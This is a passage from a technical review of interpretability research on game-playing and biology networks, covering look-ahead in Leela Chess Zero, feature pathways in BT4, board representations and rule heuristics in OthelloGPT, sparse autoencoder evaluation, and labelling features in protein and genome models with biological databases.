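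The result also covers only one of the four directions a ladder can take, although the others seem to have similar channels. The test boards used only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. The researchers thought a general account of how the whole network works was almost certainly out of reach with the methods of the time, and they did not explain why Go engines evaluate large circular groups incorrectly.

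### Looking ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that also learns from self-play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether its network works out future moves in a single run, without the search program. They studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, which reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when it played without search. The network handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a word, so every square has its own activation vector at every layer.

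The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so move 1 is Leela's, move 2 is the opponent's reply, and move 3 is Leela's next move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have one winning move and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not, since simple pattern recognition might be enough to solve the others.

In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn must take it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If Leela computes this sequence before moving the knight, its activations at h4 should affect the choice. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly changed Leela's output but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied the activation of one square at one layer from the altered position into the run on the original.

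At layer 10, copying the square where move 3 lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where move 1 lands, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found one way this information reaches the first move. Each attention layer has 24 heads, and each head has 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square draws from every other. One head often carries information from the landing square of move 3 to that of move 1. Setting the single weight that links those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller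 effect. Another 78 heads link squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart, and some of them appear to compute what a piece could do after move 3.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict where move 3 would land. It gives each square y a score:

score(y) = (U·h_y)·(V·h₁)

Here h₁ is the activation on the landing square of move 1, h_y is the activation on square y, and U and V are tables of learned weights. After layer 12, the square with the highest score was the right one 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

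The 92% applies only to puzzles that have a single best line and that Leela solves. Sacrifices are overrepresented in these puzzles, and moves 1 and 2 land on the same square in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the rest. Leela might do little look-ahead in quiet positions. Jenner and colleagues say they do not understand the exact algorithm well, and they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

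Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the same network's look-ahead as far as move 7, Leela's fourth move, which seems close to the network's limit. The probe for move 7 was only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and copying activations on that move's square had a small effect. The head that carries information back from move 3 also carries it back from move 5 in some types of puzzle, but it hardly matters in others. For some three-move patterns, no single head stood out.

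Cruz also found signs that the network compares lines. When Leela was split between two first moves, disrupting the activation at the square where move 3 of one line would land often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Only about 600 of some 4 million puzzles met this and the test's other conditions, and the groups tested had only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Cruz cannot say whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A general planning procedure might also work in unfamiliar positions, while a large collection of patterns could fail where none of them fits. Tracing the network's moves on known puzzles does not show which one it uses.

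### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Even a correctly identified mechanism may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) re-examined the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Using a version of a technique called the logit lens, they switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and read the resulting move probabilities to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there.

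In many puzzles, the network's middle layers selected the winning move but its final output was a different one. Sandmann and colleagues, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solved. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network played a quiet move instead.

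The look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could find move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the attention weight described above made the correct move even less likely. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate output of the network, which estimates the result of the game, rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A researcher who assumed that the look-ahead mechanism determined the move would therefore have been wrong in thousands of positions.

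Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play that grows in the late layers. They measured it with some of the Stockfish 8 concepts that McGrath and colleagues used, such as threats from the opponent. They estimated the direction in the activations that makes the network put more weight on reducing those threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best settings raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

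This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the preference may not account for the whole figure. On the general set, the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it may help partly because puzzles reward bold moves. The researchers don't describe how the late layers produce the preference. In actual play, the engine can still find the forgotten moves given enough search, but it takes longer than it would if the network's last layer had kept them.

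### A sparse copy of every layer

The chess studies above looked for one kind of computation, but Lin and colleagues tried to make a whole network traceable. They chose BT4, a newer and stronger network from the Leela Chess Zero project. Without search, BT4 solved 93.2% of a set of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to five moves, and it won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

For the neurons in each layer, they trained a transcoder. Since a transcoder doesn't cover attention, they also trained a sparse substitute for each attention layer. The activation of one attention feature on square i is

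z_i = Σⱼ A_ij·(w·x_j)

where x_j is the activation vector on square j, w is the direction that the feature reads, and A_ij sets how much square i draws from square j. Each term in the sum belongs to one square, so a researcher can see, for example, that a feature is active on h7 because of the bishop on d3. Every layer has 16,384 features of each kind, with 30 of each kind active on any square.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and raw neurons 2.05. To keep the comparison blind, the players did not see which squares the attention features drew from, so their score may be too low. The features looked coherent to three people, which is weaker evidence than showing that their labels are right.

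For the labels, Lin and colleagues used the rules of chess to write a rule for each of 21 features, then calculated precision and recall. Precision is the share of squares where the feature is active that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active. If a feature is active on 100 squares and 70 of them fit the rule, precision is 70%. If 600 squares fit the rule in total, recall is 70 out of 600, or about 12%.

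Features for single pieces, such as "opponent's knight", had 100% precision and recall. Tactical features did worse. One for positions in which a check forces the loss of a rook or queen had 71.5% precision and 11.6% recall, and one for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen had 67.0% precision and 10.0% recall. Low recall suggests that the label is broader than the feature, perhaps because the dictionary has split one idea into many narrower entries. A researcher who used the checkmate feature to detect these threats would miss nine in ten of them. The 21 features were chosen as interpretable examples from dictionaries with about 490,000 entries in total.

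To trace a move, the researchers subtract each active feature's contribution from the activations in turn and record how much the move's probability changes. For their main example, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects and linked pairs of them wherever removing the earlier feature changed the later one's activation by more than 10%. They call the resulting map of the features behind one move in one position a reasoning pathway.

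### The missed checkmate

In their main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, which the bishop on d3 protects. Black's rook on f7 would defend the pawn, but Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 finds a checkmate in one move 99.6% of the time, but here it gives this move, Qxh7+, a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to taking the knight on g7 with a pawn.

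Part of the pathway makes sense to a chess player. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut these connections, the probability of the checkmate fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this probably pushes the network into a state it would never reach in a game.

The result for the rook was clearer. A feature for squares that the opponent's rook covers was active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct because the knight blocks the rook. When the researchers copied the feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.32%. Several later features for an attack on h7 also switched off completely.

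They then looked for the reason that the network was missing the win, and found that it depended on White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. They removed the pawn from the board, and separately removed the feature that represents it:

| Move | Original position | Pawn taken off the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
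| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The feature is in the first layer and is active wherever White has a pawn, so removing it on g2 hides that pawn from the rest of the network. Removing the pawn from the board would also have shown that it matters. Looking inside the network would add something if it showed how the pawn affects the choice of move.

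Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn matters because it protects White's queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature reduced the activation of a later feature for exchanging queens by 37%. That later feature is more active when the queen has protection (correlation 0.52). They infer that without the pawn the network treats its queen as exposed and moves it, while with the pawn it overvalues its defences and chooses a more cautious move.

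The measured effects support only part of this explanation. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly, at twice its contribution, raised the probability of the checkmate by 3.62 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62. Another proposed link, through a feature for threats against White's king, lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. Unless the links have a much larger effect together than separately, most of the route from the pawn to the move is still unknown.

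Removing the pawn may also have changed the network's choice mainly by making the alternatives worse. The network's raw score for the checkmate rose by about 1.5, but its scores for the pawn capture and the queen's capture on d7 fell by about 3.1 and 4.2. This would explain why the other moves scored well in the original position, but not why a checkmate in one didn't score higher still. The diagnosis resembles the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found, although here the network's first choice was a capture with check, not a quiet move.

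### What the traces leave out

Lin and colleagues describe some pathways that fit well with how strong players think. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and checkmate on h4 as the puzzle above, features for a rook attack on h4 contributed to the choice of the sacrifice. This supports the earlier evidence of look-ahead, this time in a stronger network. In a harder position, BT4 gave its highest probability, 42.7%, to a knight sacrifice that a player rated above 2100 might miss. Judging by the pathway, the move opened a file for a rook, prepared a queen check and helped develop a bishop.

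These are selected cases, and the researchers mainly examined moves with a probability above 25%, because noise affects them less. They describe their study as limited to one architecture. *Chessformer* (2026), an unrelated project, does little to show whether the findings apply to others. It applies transcoders to another chess transformer, MAIA-3, but to only two of its layers, partly to limit computation and partly because those layers had seemed the most readable.

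The sparse copies are also imperfect. On average, their error was under 30% of the size of the layer's real output, and they explained more than 60% of the variation in every layer. The attention copies did worst in the middle layers, where much of the look-ahead takes place in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Lin and colleagues intervene on the original network, so these errors do not build up from one layer to the next, but the pathways still leave out whatever the copies fail to capture.

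Some of the features that the copies capture are unreadable. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including reconstruction error, ideas that take more than one direction to represent, and their own limited understanding of whole-board patterns. Many features were easier to understand as part of a pathway than alone, which may be one reason language models labelled them unreliably.

Explaining why BT4 chose one move over another means tracing two pathways, because the two share few features. Among the 100 most influential features for each of its top two moves, the overlap averaged 7.05%, and it was only 1.63% when BT4 strongly favoured one move. The researchers take this as evidence that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel. Comparing two moves in one position therefore means reading perhaps 200 features, many with labels that nobody has checked.

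## Small networks trained on Othello and chess, where the right answer is known

Researchers can check few of the labels they give to a strong chess network's features, because nobody knows exactly what such a network ought to represent. The board game Othello removes much of that difficulty, because a short program can work out the board after any list of moves, and researchers can train a network to make legal moves without training it to play well. If a narrow domain makes a network easy to understand, these Othello networks should be easy to understand.

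In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

### A network that never sees the board

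Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, about 25 million weights and an activation vector of 512 numbers. The input represents the 60 playable squares as arbitrary symbols, with no information about which squares are neighbours. The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so its training data contained information about the rules but not about good strategy.

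On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had not seen in training.

The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer of OthelloGPT, little better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of neurons got only 1.7% wrong at OthelloGPT's best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so most of the computation that works out the board must happen inside OthelloGPT rather than in the probe.

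To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe reported one square differently, for example as black instead of white. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 edited boards, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59, so the network applied the rules correctly to positions that could not have occurred in its training data.

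### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then read 99% of squares correctly by the middle layers and 99.6% at best, compared with about 75% with the colour labels.

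Suppose a direction in the activations has a positive reading when the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move. A positive reading then means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. A linear probe for "black" would have to flip the sign of the reading depending on whose turn it is, which no fixed weighted sum can do.

Editing the network's internal board became much simpler with the right directions. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square was enough to change the disc's owner in the network's predictions, with an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc gave an average of 0.02. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake over colours as an example of the danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a model. Colour was the obvious way to label the discs, and it was slightly wrong even in a game with only three possible states for each square. An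 auditor who had relied on the first linear probes might have concluded that the network did not track the board.

Later work supports the main finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. The models had learned very similar board features. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the original probes with simple summaries of the moves, because many squares can be guessed correctly without working out any captures. The most detailed summary gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The claim that OthelloGPT tracks the board holds up best when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

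Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the calculation. A square stays occupied once someone plays on it, so the network only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. The first attention layer does this, and a probe directly after it tells empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Finding a disc's owner takes more layers, because the disc may have changed colour several times. The network also has a direction for "this disc has just flipped".

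From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. This does not fit a simple account in which it works out the board first and then the legal moves. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves.

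### Many small rules instead of one algorithm

These studies left open how the network works out the board from a list of moves, and the legal moves from the board. In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. For example, one neuron is active when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron is also active when the discs have the wrong colours for a capture, and later layers then have to correct the network's representation of the board.

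The second half of the network has neurons that detect when a move is legal. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as an empty G1 with one opposing disc beside it and the player's own disc beyond that. To measure how well a neuron matches a group of patterns, the researchers used a score called F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score reaches 1 only if the neuron is active on every board with one of the patterns and on no others. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to a single square matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Allowing any neuron and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the figure to 90.6%.

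Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its square by only 1.5% on average, so no single one matters much. In the last layer, switching them off raised the probability by 15%, because the neurons there suppress legal moves. The researchers suspect this suppression helps the network spread its probability evenly over all legal moves, as training on random games requires. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

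The researchers' best guess is that OthelloGPT relies on many independent rules of thumb, though they cannot rule out that it also uses a single simple algorithm. This could explain why the network, which has 25 million weights, still occasionally makes an illegal move, while a short program that encoded the rules never would.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, such as "is the disc on D1 the opponent's?" In layer 5, trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when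 they removed the neurons instead.

A more precise test switched off all the neurons whose rules mention one particular pattern that makes a given square legal. It compared boards where only that pattern made the square legal with boards where a different pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the square's probability fell by more than nine tenths on 34.4% of the first group of boards and 7.9% of the second. The rules therefore identified neurons that matter for the right pattern. But on about two thirds of the first group, the network still gave the square at least a tenth of its earlier probability, so it must have other ways of recognising the move.

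The remaining 55% of neurons in that layer have no good description yet. Singh and colleagues suggest that some depend on longer rules or continuous quantities, or that the network spreads some calculations over many neurons. They also cite Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not behave like rules.

A bag of rules may be close to the best that this kind of network can do. Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that the natural way to find the board is to replay the game, which can take 60 steps in sequence, while the network has only eight layers. It also cannot build on the finished board from the previous move, because that board is ready only in a layer too late for the network to use it. Another commenter added that many local checks done in parallel may still amount to one short algorithm, if a short description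 can generate them all. The rule of Othello is such a description for the 1,036 patterns, since it generates every one of them. An auditor could then start from the rule and look for places where the network departs from it, which would be much less work than describing 2,048 neurons in every layer.

### The same game with different training

Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on about 112,000 games from human championships. The copy's first choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the flexible probes got at least 9.4% of the board squares wrong when applied to it.

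This copy does not seem to represent the board consistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes experiments on it by Vafa, Chen and colleagues from 2024. When two openings led to the same board, the network could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The copy trained on random games did not have these problems.

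Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and represent the board in a way that probes can read, while probably relying on memorised patterns from its training games. The copy trained on championship games is a weak example, because its move predictions and its board representation were both well short of perfect. A probe's average score on ordinary games can still hide inconsistencies in how a network handles one board reached by two unusual routes, because such pairs of routes are rare in ordinary games.

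The two copies also differ in how easily a person can follow their choices. Li and colleagues changed how the network represented one square at a time and measured how far the probability of its chosen move fell. In the copy trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network imitating players who are trying to win. Size and domain cannot explain the difference, because the copies share both. But the championship copy trained on less than a hundredth as many games, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of strategy from that of scarce data.

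### Scoring an autoencoder against the board

Othello and chess also let researchers measure what sparse autoencoders miss, which is nearly impossible with ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on OthelloGPT and as many on the chess network of the same design, which learned from written records of 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers compared the features each autoencoder learned with a list of every possible fact of the form "this kind of piece is on this square", and scored the autoencoders in two ways.

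Their first score, coverage, measures how well single entries match each fact. An entry counts as "on" when its activation passes a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each fact, they take the highest F1 of any entry, and coverage is the average of these F1 values.

For the second score, board reconstruction, they use the whole dictionary. On 1,000 games, they label each entry with every fact that is true at least 95% of the times the entry is on. On 1,000 other games, they rebuild each board by assuming a fact is true if any entry with that label is on, and calculate F1 for the result.

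Coverage and reconstruction can differ widely. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and four entries each respond to a different 250 of them, perhaps because each also requires a pawn on a certain square. Each entry has 100% precision and 25% recall, so its F1 is 0.4, and the coverage score for this fact is 0.4. Together the four entries find the knight every time, so its reconstruction is perfect.

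| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sparse autoencoder | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Same, on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders therefore captured most of the board, but rarely with one entry for each fact. An appendix to the paper gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the table probably shows the most favourable figures. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in OthelloGPT.

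The coverage figure for Othello may be too low. Cao and colleagues, who reused the scoring method, explain that it averages over 192 facts but gives no credit for the 64 about whether each square is empty. A perfect dictionary would score only 128/192, or 0.667. If the 2024 figure of 0.52 has the same flaw, it is about 78% of the maximum. The probe's 0.99 is above that maximum, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

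Measures that need no known answers had missed some of these differences. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 entries did equally well on the usual tests of an autoencoder, such as how well the network predicts moves when a reconstruction replaces its activations, but the larger ones had better board scores. The autoencoder's design also matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, each adjusted to have roughly 180 to 260 entries active at once, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94.

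High scores also need checking against simple explanations. Karvonen and colleagues ignored chess pieces on their starting squares because an autoencoder can guess those from how far into the game record it is. An autoencoder on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.01 for reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 without it.

Concepts that need more chess knowledge were harder to detect, even with probes. A linear probe detected check with an F1 of 1.00 but reached only 0.68 for forks, 0.67 for pins and 0.66 for a chance to capture the queen. The best autoencoder entries for forks and pins scored 0.38 and 0.33. Karvonen and colleagues take the probe scores as a sign that the network does not represent these concepts linearly, and say more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. Having names for pins and forks does not help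 a researcher if the network lacks the concepts or stores them in another form.

### Why the dictionaries missed facts

OthelloGPT's activation vectors have 512 dimensions. Two kinds of disc on 64 squares give 128 facts about the board, so each fact could have its own direction at right angles to all the others, with 384 dimensions to spare. Chess has 768 such facts, or 736 without the 32 that put a pawn on the first or last rank. Both counts exceed 512, so if each fact had its own direction in a vector of that size, the directions could not all be at right angles.

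Autoencoders reconstructed the board better in Othello than in chess, but the gap in coverage was small, and they did not come close to the probes in either game. If crowding were the main obstacle, they should have done much better on Othello. The probes' scores of 0.98 and 0.99 also show that the networks held the facts in a form that a weighted sum can read. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the autoencoders or from how the researchers scored them.

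One likely cause is the penalty on active entries. Suppose that two facts, both present with strength 1, have directions d₁ and d₂ at right angles. An autoencoder with a separate entry for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points midway between them, (d₁ + d₂)/√2, with an activation of √2, gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors entries that merge facts which often occur together. Karvonen and colleagues found many such entries, including one kind for "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3".

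The assumption that few features are present at once also fails in Othello. After t moves the board holds t + 4 discs, or about 34 on average over a full game, so more than a quarter of the 128 facts are true at a typical moment. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 facts are true, or about 4%. Othello's higher density makes it a poor fit for a method designed to explain each activation vector with a short list of features.

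The network may not store facts about the board as separate items. Cao and colleagues used a type of probe from Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) that has one set of vectors for squares and another for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and combines them to read any square. It reached 99.2% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as an ordinary linear probe, which reached 99.4%. If the network represents "my disc on E6" by combining a shared code for squares with a shared code for owners, a dictionary that lists every combination separately will miss that structure.

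The count of 128 is also a minimum, because the network has to store which discs have just flipped, which moves are legal and any intermediate results its rules need. It has less spare room than the subtraction suggests. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues nevertheless think that OthelloGPT is much too large for its task, and that a smaller network might have to overlap its features as language models do. OthelloGPT could therefore be easier to read than a typical specialist, but the autoencoders still left gaps. Researchers noticed those gaps only because the rules of Othello gave them a complete list of facts to compare with the dictionary.

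### Detecting illegal moves from the inside

Cao and colleagues asked whether OthelloGPT's activations reveal when a move breaks the rules. A move in Othello can be illegal in three ways: the square is occupied, the square is empty but the move traps nothing, or only the opponent could legally play there. The researchers had OthelloGPT play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its own probabilities, and 885 of the games contained no illegal moves.

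To get enough illegal moves to study, the researchers took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one, leaving the other moves unchanged. A linear probe trained on labelled examples could usually tell legal moves from illegal ones. Its detection score, the chance that it ranks an illegal move above a legal one, was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

They also tried a method that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector z at layer 5 travels from one move to the next:

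dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance at that point in legal games. If the vector normally travels 5 units at move 20, with a standard deviation of 1, and travels only 3.5 in this game, g is 1.5. The detector averages g over the move in question and the next three, then subtracts the average over the previous four. Illegal moves tend to give high values because the activations travel a shorter distance than usual.

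This method had an overall detection score of 0.68. It did best on moves that trapped nothing (0.76) and worst on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Measuring the distance between lists of autoencoder entries instead of raw activations raised the overall score to about 0.75 with the best of the eight designs, a gated autoencoder, which computes separately whether an entry is active and how strongly. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* also favours autoencoders over linear probes on OthelloGPT, because they separate combined features more cleanly. It used them to find a feature for disc stability, which earlier studies had not examined.

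A score of 0.68 is far too low for an audit. At the best threshold for raw activations, the detector caught 66% of illegal moves but flagged 32% of legal ones. It can judge 50 moves in a game, so a game with one illegal move would produce about 16 false alarms. The experiment tested the network's response to illegal moves already in its input, which is easier to arrange than catching the network about to make one. Cao and colleagues found a correlation but have not tested whether changing the activations would make the network break a rule. The probe trained on labelled examples did much better, but they needed a program that knows the rules of Othello to train it.

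## Protein and genome models, labelled with biologists' databases

A short program can supply every correct label for Othello, but nobody can write one for proteins. Researchers instead label what a network represents using shared databases in which biologists have recorded their findings for decades. Protein models therefore show how readable a specialist model is when its field has a very large expert vocabulary but no set of rules that can generate the labels.

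A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Their order largely determines how the protein folds and what it does in a cell. A protein language model treats the chain as text. ESM-2, a widely studied family of these models, was trained to predict some of the amino acids hidden in each sequence, without any information about the protein's shape or function. The smallest ESM-2 has 8 million weights in six layers and represents each amino acid as a list of 320 numbers.

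### Turning a database into labels

Swiss-Prot is the part of the protein database UniProt that curators review. Its entries mark features along a protein's chain and can label a single amino acid. These features include the active site, where an enzyme carries out its reaction, and disulfide bonds, which tie parts of the chain together. Gene Ontology instead labels the protein as a whole, using a standard vocabulary for its chemical activity, the processes it takes part in and its location in the cell.

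In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, with 10,240 features per layer. They counted a feature as "on" when its activation passed a chosen threshold, then compared where each feature was on with where Swiss-Prot marked each of 433 concepts.

Ordinary precision and recall are a poor fit for this comparison because features are often much narrower than the concepts. One feature responds to two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of certain enzymes that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never activates outside the domain, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 1.1%, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore measure precision per amino acid but recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature activates anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's F1 to 1. The adjustment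 is reasonable, but a high score then shows only that a feature marks a domain reliably, and the feature may represent a small part of it.

With 10,240 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so Simon and Zou chose the matches on 25,000 proteins and counted only those with an F1 above 0.5 on another 25,000 as well. They also repeated the whole procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with its weights shuffled.

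Common concepts need a further correction. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, compare each feature with an imaginary one that is always on. If a concept applies to a share π of the examples, that imaginary feature has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, which gives

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

They accept a label only if the real feature scores more than 0.2 above a feature that is always on. For a concept that applies to half of the examples, the always-on feature scores 0.67, so the real one needs more than 0.87. For a concept that applies to 5%, it needs more than about 0.30. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is stricter for rare concepts and more lenient for common ones.

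Gene Ontology terms describe whole proteins, so researchers check whether the proteins that activate a feature most share a term. If 5% of proteins have a certain term, about two of 40 randomly chosen proteins should have it. Finding it in 30 of the 40 proteins that activate a feature most would be strong evidence that the feature is related to the term. But comparing thousands of features with thousands of terms will produce some strong matches by chance, so the more pairs researchers test, the stronger the evidence for each match has to be.

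### How much the labels cover

In the best layer, Simon and Zou found 2,548 features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. They applied the same test to a layer's neurons, the 320 numbers in its activation vector, and at most 46 matched. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons up to 15. In the network with shuffled weights, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds each responded to a particular kind of amino acid. The biological features must therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

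Simon and Zou take the gap between features and neurons as strong evidence of superposition. But the gap is partly due to the dictionary having many more features than the layer has neurons. The 2,548 features are about a quarter of the dictionary, and the 46 neurons are about 14% of the vector. The difference in the number of concepts is more persuasive, although a neuron can respond to several concepts even when a layer has more dimensions than it needs.

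Sparse features aren't always the best detectors of biological concepts. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) compares them with the neurons inside ESM-2's layers and with the activation vector. In the smallest version of ESM-2, the neurons had an average detection score of 0.69 for structural concepts such as helices and turns, compared with 0.66 for the sparse features. For active sites, the activation vector scored 0.77, the neurons 0.75 and the sparse features 0.69. The sparse features were slightly ahead on the tags that direct proteins to parts of the cell. In a version with 650 million weights, they scored 0.94 on one chemical modification, compared with 0.70 for the neurons and 0.72 for the activation vector.

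*VFUSE*, a project to audit the protein models RoseTTAFold3 and RFDiffusion3 for hazardous designs, also had mixed results. These models predict and design protein structures. In some parts of the networks, linear probes detected hazardous designs significantly better from sparse features than from the original activations.

Other groups have found readable features in protein models, including Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of general features and features specific to one family of related proteins. Adams, Bai and colleagues hope to learn biology from the model, which would require features that the databases do not already describe.

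Researchers can label a genome model similarly, using records of where genes and other elements lie in DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on DNA from organisms across the tree of life. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on it and reported features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where proteins that regulate genes attach, and for viral DNA lodged in bacterial genomes. Biologists already had names for all of these, so the result is evidence that the method finds familiar biology in DNA too, but it shows little about how much else the network represents.

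### Whether a labelled feature controls anything

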